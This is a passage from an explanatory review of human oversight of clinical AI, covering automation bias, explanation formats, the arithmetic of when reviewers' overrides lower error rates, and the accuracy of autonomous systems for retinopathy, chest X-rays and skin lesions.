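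The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes don't explain the drop.

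A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may examine each patient less thoroughly. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that weren't recorded. A stronger design would include similar centres that didn't introduce AI over the same months, to show how much detection changed without it.

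Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and watched the screen less actively on days without them. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a loss of skill would need retraining. The immediate effect on the override is the same either way, because a doctor who no longer spots adenomas by herself can't tell when the software has missed one.

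### A warning light for doubtful advice

If reviewers can't check everything, the software could show them where to look. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2026 trial, after their earlier trial showed that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered doctors' scores. They had 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw a "nudge", a design feature meant to steer behaviour without restricting choice.

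The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light next to each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

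Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice, where the nudge could have had opposite effects. A red light may stop a doctor from following an error, but it may also lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis if it appears on good advice. Since each kind of advice made up half the cases, the two effects should average about 7.6 points. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it lowered scores by 3 points on right advice, the gain on wrong advice was about 18.

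A hospital would need to know whether the nudge also lowers reviewers' scores when the advice is right, because its software will be right far more than half the time. Suppose the advice is right in 95 cases out of 100. If the nudge raised scores by 15 points on wrong advice and left them unchanged on right advice, the average would rise by about three-quarters of a point. If it raised scores by 18 points on wrong advice but lowered them by 3 on right advice, the average would fall by about 2 points. A hospital might still accept a lower average if the errors the nudge prevented were much more dangerous than the ones it caused.

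The light can also only warn about errors that the rating models detect. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and three capable models may well have detected them. But all three would give a confident rating to an error they share. In the woman's case, if each model read the same summary without a potassium result, the light could be green, and her doctor would have even less reason to open the laboratory page. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear whether the light was needed or whether a plain reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes would have worked as well. Clinicians may also dislike the light, since those whom Rahdari and colleagues interviewed disliked advice expressed in probabilities.

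### When explanations help and when they persuade

Another remedy is to have the software give its reasons, so that the reviewer can check them for flaws. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. A control group worked without AI. Of the three groups shown GPT-4's output, one saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

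The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, at 12.2 percentage points above the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points above the group that saw the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors, but the rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model don't really support this.

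| What the radiologists saw | Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed the model just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. The reasoning made them more willing to accept a correct diagnosis, even when the reasoning itself contained mistakes, which suggests that they may not have examined it closely. GPT-4 was also correct for 80% of the patients when it reasoned step by step, against 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and this difference could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The reasoning still had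 an advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether the output was correct. But it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong.

The list of five diagnoses did worst of the three formats. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 80% of assessments if the explanation was wrong too, and in 63.3% if the explanation was right. With the single diagnosis, those figures were 30.6% and 25.0%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so a doctor chooses from it and stops thinking of other diseases. That is plausible, and a little worrying, because doctors are taught to make such lists to keep an open mind. The comparison is loose, though, because the list's first choice was wrong for 7 patients and the step-by-step diagnosis for only 4, so the percentages come from small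 and partly different sets.

The skin study by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared types of explanation among people with very different levels of knowledge. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, or with a heat map of the image, similar images, or a language model's written explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but says the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. Xu's experiment comes close to a direct test for lay people.

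When the AI was right, the written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but a lay person would not usually know that this kind of benign mole can be asymmetric too. The explanations rarely contained invented features, but they often relied on features that were ambiguous in the image.

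Lay people still gained overall from the written explanations, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. Compared with the bare prediction, an explanation raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI. Above that level, explanations increase the total number of right answers, but they still make people more likely to believe a wrong prediction.

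Wrong AI predictions made almost no difference to physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Zewe attributes this to clinicians recognising the AI's mistakes. That is doubtful because the physicians were right about only one image in nine to begin with, so they had very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without lowering her score. Medical students given the same task deferred somewhat more than the physicians, which suggests that experience helps, although the measure has the weakness already described.

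The written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy better than they did without AI. But they didn't improve accuracy more than the bare prediction did: the gain was 17.7 points with the written explanation and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Better-matched confidence could still be useful, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague or order another test, which neither experiment allowed.

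Both experiments suggest that an explanation helps most when the reader can compare it with something else. A lay person looking at a mole has only the explanation, but the woman's doctor can check it against her file. A useful explanation of "renew" would therefore list the results the software had used, and the doctor might then notice that potassium was missing. A paragraph on why lisinopril suits patients with high blood pressure would be fluent and correct, but it wouldn't help the doctor.

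### Deciding before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before the AI shows its own. Zewe's article suggests that the AI could then point out other conditions to consider. This approach is reasonable because a doctor who has already examined the evidence can compare the AI's answer with their own judgment. But the skin study only weakly supports a firm rule, since final accuracy was about the same whether the AI's diagnosis came first or second.

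People who decide before seeing advice still use it. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, asked for their decisions, and then let them reconsider with advice from GPT-4. The physicians were willing to change their decisions, and their accuracy improved. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy also rose. These studies show that good advice can still help people who decide first. Neither had a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show that deciding first protects people from bad advice.

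Some evidence suggests that reviewers can lose the benefit of a machine's advice if they form their own judgment first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. A doctor who has committed to an answer may reject a correct suggestion just as she would a wrong one.

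The larger drawback is that the software saves almost no time if the woman's doctor has to review the file and decide on the renewal before seeing its suggestion. The clinic probably bought it to save her time. It could instead require a first decision on only a random sample of renewals. For each patient in the sample, the clinic could compare the doctor's decisions before and after she saw the suggestion, and count how often she changed a right decision to a wrong one. This would measure the problem with a tolerable loss of time, but it would protect only the patients in the sample.

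### Planting known errors

A clinic can also test its reviewers with cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. For renewals, the clinic would create a fictitious patient with high potassium, put a draft marked "renew" in the queue, and see whether the doctor approves it. Unlike a laboratory experiment, this test takes place amid months of mostly correct output.

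The mammography study by Evans and colleagues is good evidence that planted cases can measure vigilance in real clinical work, since the radiologists' miss rate there was more than twice their rate in the test session. It is weaker evidence that planting a few cases makes people more vigilant. The radiologists missed a smaller share of cancers when half the mammograms showed cancer, but a clinic could not make half of its renewals fake. Cases were planted slowly in the screening service, so cancers stayed rare and the radiologists kept missing them. Prompt feedback after each miss might help when fewer cases are planted, but none of the trials of AI advice described above tested that. Planting errors more often could also make doctors too ready to object, and patients would then wait for safe prescriptions while someone resolved the false alarm.

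Even measuring a doctor's catch rate takes a long time. If the clinic plants one error in every 200 renewals, a doctor has to review 4,000 renewals to see 20 planted errors. If she catches 14, her measured rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the clinic can't tell whether she is careful or misses half the errors. Pooling the results of ten doctors would give a useful rate for the clinic as a whole, but not for any one doctor.

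The clinic also has to keep planted renewals from reaching a pharmacy and tell doctors that such tests happen, or the doctors may reasonably feel that their employer has tricked them. The planted errors need to be realistic too. A dose ten times too high is easy to plant but also easy to catch, so a good score on it is weak evidence that doctors would notice subtler mistakes. If the clinic hasn't realised that the software overlooks potassium results, it won't think to plant that kind of error.

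## When does a human check lower the error rate?

A human check lowers the error rate when the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. This depends on how often the software is wrong, how often she corrects its wrong outputs, and how often she changes its correct outputs to wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of an override

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to renew a prescription, and let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of the machine's wrong decisions (her catch rate) and wrongly reverses a share f of its right ones (her false-reversal rate). The errors left after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

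error rate with review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is e, so review helps only if

ed > (1 − e)f

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which she introduces one. When the software is accurate, e is small, so she has few errors to correct and many right decisions that she could wrongly change.

In two hypothetical cases, a doctor reviews 10,000 renewals decided by software. In each case, she catches 40% of the software's errors and wrongly reverses 2% of its correct decisions.

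| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 50 |
| Errors she catches | 200 | 20 |
| Right decisions she reverses | 190 | 199 |
| Errors after review | 490 (4.9%) | 229 (about 2.3%) |

Her checks prevent a net ten errors with the weaker software but more than quadruple the number of errors with the better software, although she is equally careful with both.

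The condition is equivalent to e > f ÷ (d + f), so this doctor breaks even at a machine error rate of about 4.8%. At 0.5%, even catching all 50 machine errors would not make up for the 199 she adds. To break even at her present catch rate, she would have to cut her false reversals to about 1 in 500 correct decisions. Skitka's students caught about 47% of their aid's errors and got about 6% of the other events wrong, so their break-even point was about 11%, just below the aid's actual error rate of 12%.

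In practice, d and f change as the software improves. As errors become rarer, the doctor may stop overriding the software altogether. Both rates then fall to zero, and the review takes up her time without changing any decisions.

### When one error is worse than another

The woman with high potassium could develop a dangerous heart rhythm if the clinic renews her lisinopril. If the doctor holds up a safe renewal by mistake, the patient usually waits only a day or two. If each error the doctor catches would have done H times as much harm as each error she adds, review reduces total harm when edH > (1 − e)f. For the better software in the table, H has to be more than about 10.

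An average value of H can hide large differences in harm between errors, though. Suppose, in another constructed case, that 5 of that software's 50 errors are grave, each doing as much harm as 100 delayed renewals, and that each of the other 45 does as much harm as one delay. Without review, the total harm equals 545 delays. If the doctor catches 2 grave errors and 18 minor ones, and adds 199 delays, the total falls to 526. Her review slightly reduces the harm, even though it raises the number of errors from 50 to 229. But if she catches 1 grave error and 19 minor ones, her catch rate is still 40% and the total rises to 625. A clinic that keeps its reviewers to guard against rare, grave errors therefore needs to know how often they catch those errors in particular.

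A reviewer who takes harm into account will also accept some reversals of right decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) models radiologists' decisions. In its model, a doctor should act on a suspected disease when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, she should act once the probability of disease passes about 9%. Most patients near that threshold will be healthy. If the machine had cleared them, each decision to act would count as a false reversal, even though it was sensible.

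### Person, machine, and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), as they do when renewing a prescription or approving a scan.

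Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is a stricter test than the override formula, which compares it only with the AI. The two tests are the same when the AI outperforms the person, and in those experiments adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. They classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Since e was 27% in both tasks, the different results must come from d and f. To reduce the error rate from 27% to 10% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On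 the hotel reviews, they must have replaced at least 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern with generative AI. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits were small, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether adding a person improves on the AI.

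In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, first released in 2023, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

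Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions came from the same X-rays they were reading. If a faint shadow made a radiologist suspect disease and also raised the AI's predicted probability of disease, the radiologist counted the prediction as new evidence, even though it largely reflected the same shadow.

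*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) is a reanalysis that covers 15 findings instead of the original two. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that good reviewers have to know when they are likely to be right.

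Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The override formula also supports dividing the cases, because e varies among them. Suppose the better software in the constructed example flags 200 of the 10,000 renewals as doubtful, and those 200 contain 40 of its 50 errors. If the doctor reviews only those, at the same rates as before, she removes 16 errors and adds about 3, leaving about 37 instead of 229. The 37 include 10 errors in renewals that nobody reviewed. The gain depends on the software flagging the right cases.

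### Trials with clinicians

An earlier trial found that physicians using a language model scored worse than the model alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve on this with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Seventy US physicians working through written cases scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they could use the AI from the start.

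The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract, based on only 30 of its answers. Neither way of working differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial does not show whether the physicians improved its answers, worsened them or made no difference. Participants pasted in both the case and their own answers, and the transcripts suggested that those answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

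The reviewer's contribution was much clearer in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a 2025 randomized trial on electromyography (a test of electrical activity in muscles). On a score where 1 is best, the AI's reports averaged 0.70, while physicians' reports averaged 0.94 with or without the AI. Letting the AI report alone would have produced much worse reports, but its help did not improve the physicians' reports, so a hospital would need another reason to use it, such as saving time.

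Studies comparing clinicians with and without a language model are still rare. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models up to September 2025. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten such comparisons that met its criteria. Its pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy uses two of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a twelvefold fall in correct answers to a thirty-threefold rise. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on the AI's results.

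### Why an override rate says little

Hospitals and insurers can easily count how often reviewers change the machine's decision. In the formula's terms, this override rate is ed + (1 − e)f, the errors removed plus the errors added. Review lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds, and hospitals and insurers can't tell whether it does from the override rate alone.

Suppose two reviewers check software that is wrong in 5% of cases. One catches 70% of its errors and wrongly reverses 0.4% of its right decisions. The other catches 10% and wrongly reverses 3.6%. Both override 3.9% of decisions, but the first lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.9%, while the second raises it to 7.9%.

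In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's recommendation. When the two differed, senior residents rejected the recommendation 16% of the time and junior residents 20%. After rejecting it, the senior residents were right in 14 of 30 cases and the junior residents in 8 of 48. A manager who saw only the rejection rates would have missed this difference. The numbers are small, however, and because the clinicians answered first, they were not quite reviewing the AI's decisions.

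Together, the clinicians, including professors, rejected 104 recommendations and ended up right in 33 of those cases. If the AI was right in more than 33 of the other 71, accepting every recommendation would have produced fewer errors.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs as a large hospital system introduced AI. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, which would lower their false reversals, or they may have begun to defer to it, which would lower their catch rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both possible. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, and the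 rates alone don't show which group served patients better.

Later scans offer a partial check. Some patients were scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not find. In 54% of these new scans, neither a radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, but treatment may also have dissolved a real clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and doctors presumably did not choose them at random.

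In 102,059 virtual primary care visits, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cautions that this agreement rate does not measure accuracy, because the clinicians could see the list and their own choices were the only standard of comparison.

### Why studies seldom report the two rates

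To measure d and f, researchers have to record the machine's decision before anyone changes it, then establish the right answer in every case, including those where the reviewer agreed. Often the decision itself determines whether anyone can learn the right answer. If the insurer refuses the man's back scan, there is no image to show whether he needed it. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by having five specialists assess every patient, so their "accuracy" means agreement with a panel of experts.

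Good software also makes too few errors for a precise estimate of the share that people catch. At an error rate of 0.5%, a study of 1,000 cases would contain about five errors. Experimenters usually add more, but doing so changes the share that people catch.

A hospital cannot estimate what share of an AI's errors its doctors will catch from their overall accuracy. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), a study of 69 physicians, participants were less accurate on cases the AI got wrong, even when they had not seen its output. Some images are hard for everyone. A doctor who is right 90% of the time may therefore catch far fewer than 90% of the AI's errors.

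### What the clinician knows that the record leaves out

Defenders of human review can reply that a test case contains only what someone wrote down. The woman's doctor may know that she has been ill all week, or that she stopped taking her tablets a month ago. Such knowledge would raise d, but experiments with written cases cannot detect the increase.

The radiology experiment provides some support for this. Its AI used only the X-ray, and giving radiologists the patient's clinical history brought their assessments 4.0% closer to the experts' standard. This shows that information the AI lacks can be valuable, but newer software may be able to read the notes, vital signs and laboratory results that made up the history. The possible gain was also fairly modest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its prediction with the judgement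 of a radiologist who had seen the history scored 0.88.

Written cases also favour the AI because someone else has already gathered the facts. The cases that Everett and colleagues used included the history, physical examination and test results, even when the AI worked "alone". In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the physicians had to get the facts through conversation. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. AI remained useful under these more realistic conditions, but a physician conducted every consultation, so the comparison can't show how well the AI would have done without one.

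If human checks reduce errors because people learn things that are not in the record, the benefit depends on who does the checking. A doctor who clears a queue of renewals without speaking to any of the patients has the same file as the software. An insurer's physician who has never met a patient with a weak leg lacks what the patient's own doctor learned by examining him. Knowledge from outside the record is a good reason to involve someone who has seen the patient, or to give the reviewer time to telephone, but a much weaker reason to have a stranger read the same record again.

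A trial could measure how much speaking to the patient changes reviewers' error rate. It would randomly assign some reviewers to speak to the patient before deciding and others to work from the file, then compare both groups with the machine alone. The researchers would need to log the machine's decision before the review and follow up every patient, including those whose requests the reviewers refused.

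## How accurate are clinical systems that decide without a clinician?

In some clinics, software already analyses a patient's photograph or scan, and if it finds no disease, the patient goes home without a doctor having looked at the image. A specialist sees the patients the software flags and can correct false alarms, so the main danger is that it clears people who are sick. These missed cases are hard to count once doctors stop reading the images.

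### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The IDx-DR system lets staff in a primary care office photograph the eyes and get a result during the visit. In 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine.

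Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested autonomous diagnostic software at ten primary care sites on people with diabetes but no known retinopathy. The software checked whether either eye showed more than mild retinopathy, or swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina. Patients above that threshold should see an eye specialist, and US guidelines have those below it return in a year. The correct answers came from graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who had wider, stereoscopic photographs taken by expert photographers and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The software had only the photographs that clinic staff took after four hours' training.

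Of the 819 patients whose results the researchers could compare, 198 had disease above the threshold. The software found 173 of them and missed 25. It also wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 patients below the threshold. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7%. The trial's target for sensitivity, 85%, falls within the confidence interval, so the true figure could be a little below the target. The software found every patient with the most advanced retinopathy, but it missed 4 of the 51 patients whose sight was in danger according to the photographs and scans together.

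Another 33 patients got no result because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of these patients had disease above the threshold. A clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would send those 10 home, so clinics need a rule for failed images as well as for positive results.

The software looks only for diabetic retinopathy. It did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. An eye doctor might have noticed these, and a patient might take a clear result to mean that her eyes are healthy. But doctors also miss cases of retinopathy. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Without the software, many people with diabetes would realistically get no eye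 examination.

There is less evidence on accuracy in routine use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's statement that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed IDx-DR, but that figure doesn't show how many patients those clinics wrongly sent home. The newest accuracy evidence comes from validation studies. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) compared a rival system, AEYE-DS, with a panel of experts in three studies of more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker. A third system, EyeArt, reached 95.7% sensitivity on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The same article points out that removing the clinician means losing continual feedback. If nobody grades the cleared photographs,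 a clinic can't calculate its own sensitivity.

### Chest X-rays

The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray as normal if it is highly confident and leaves the rest to a radiologist. ChestLink was certified for autonomous use in Europe in 2022, according to *Oxipit*, a page by Sectra, which bought the company in April 2026. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends that a hospital first run the software on old X-rays, then let it draft reports that staff monitor, and finally let it report alone.

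In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. The tool flagged 1,090 of these (99.1%), while the hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because it also flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays (72%), and flagging more X-rays makes it less likely to miss an abnormal one.

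The tool cleared 130 X-rays as normal, but 10 of them were abnormal. Nearly 8% of its "normal" results were therefore wrong, even though it missed fewer than 1% of all the abnormal X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues' review of 11 studies, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), includes two much larger studies that show the reverse pattern, one of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates and one of patients in the Indian health system.

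| Task and place | Abnormal cases cleared | As a share of all abnormal cases | As a share of all cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, US primary care | 25 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Chest X-rays, Danish hospitals | 10 | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Chest X-rays, UAE visa screening | 749 | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| Chest X-rays, India | 1,011 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

In the Indian study, the software cleared a third of all the abnormal X-rays, but only 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. Abnormal X-rays were so rare there (about 0.3%) that software clearing every X-ray would have been right about 99.7% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise either the 1-in-1,000 figure or the one-third figure, so a hospital should ask for both.

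Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but the evidence in their table is weaker than they suggest. Only 2 of the 11 studies were prospective, the reviewers rated 5 as having a high risk of bias, and the best result comes from their own study in Moscow.

A later Danish study compared thresholds for an AI tool that clears unremarkable chest X-rays. Plesner's team had two radiologists sort X-rays from 1,961 patients into 1,231 "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable" ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three settings. When the tool missed 0.1% of remarkable X-rays, it cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. When it missed 1%, it cleared 47.1%, and when it missed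 2%, it cleared 52.7%. Moving from the 0.1% setting to the 1% setting clears about 165 more unremarkable X-rays and misses about 11 more remarkable ones. Moving from 1% to 2% clears only about 41 more and misses about another 12, which looks like a poor trade-off.

The study also found that when the tool was set to miss as many X-rays as the radiologists did, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, against 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the tool does not. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be as safe.

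British results look reassuring, though the error rate again depends on the denominator. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) describes software that reported 20% of X-rays from general practice as normal. It was wrong on 36, which was 0.77% of all the X-rays but about 4% of those it cleared. Auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a UK study in which ChestLink correctly cleared about 9,800 X-rays. The software also called 426 X-rays normal in which clinicians had reported abnormalities, and 15 of these were clinically significant.

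The researchers could count these errors because people had read the same X-rays. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK hospitals can't yet stop human reading, because the law requires a person to sign every report. They add that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after an X-ray is correctly reported as normal, and software given only the X-ray will not suggest one.

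### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in patients whom a doctor has referred urgently for suspected cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If the software classifies it as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Otherwise, a dermatologist takes over. A dermatologist can also check the software's result, which the NHS calls a second read. The company charges an extra £17 per case to provide one, according to NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technology.

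In company data from NHS services, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for skin cancer in general and 95% for melanoma, the most dangerous common kind. If those figures hold, the software misses about 1 melanoma in 20. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but NICE's committee noted that only 27,747 came from hospital services using a recent version and had a recorded final outcome.

An NHS report put DERM's negative predictive value (the share of cleared lesions that are benign) at 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) presents this as the software outperforming the doctors. But negative predictive value rises when cancer is rarer, so the comparison is fair only if the lesions DERM assessed were as likely to be cancerous as those the dermatologists saw.

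NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* allows the NHS to use DERM while collecting more evidence, provided services monitor its performance. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS England advised sites in December 2025 to consider starting with a second read and to drop it "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". That condition is vague because it sets no limit on missed cancers.

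The evidence on dropping the second read is mostly financial. NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership that evaluated DERM for the NHS, estimated that each £1 spent on it in hospital services returned £1.70, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In primary care, the estimate fell from £1.10 to £1.00. These are model forecasts, and they do not count cancers that DERM cleared without a dermatologist's review. To find out how many cancers its software misses, a site would have to compare the software's results with a full set of second reads before dropping them, then follow the cleared patients through biopsy and cancer records.

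### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

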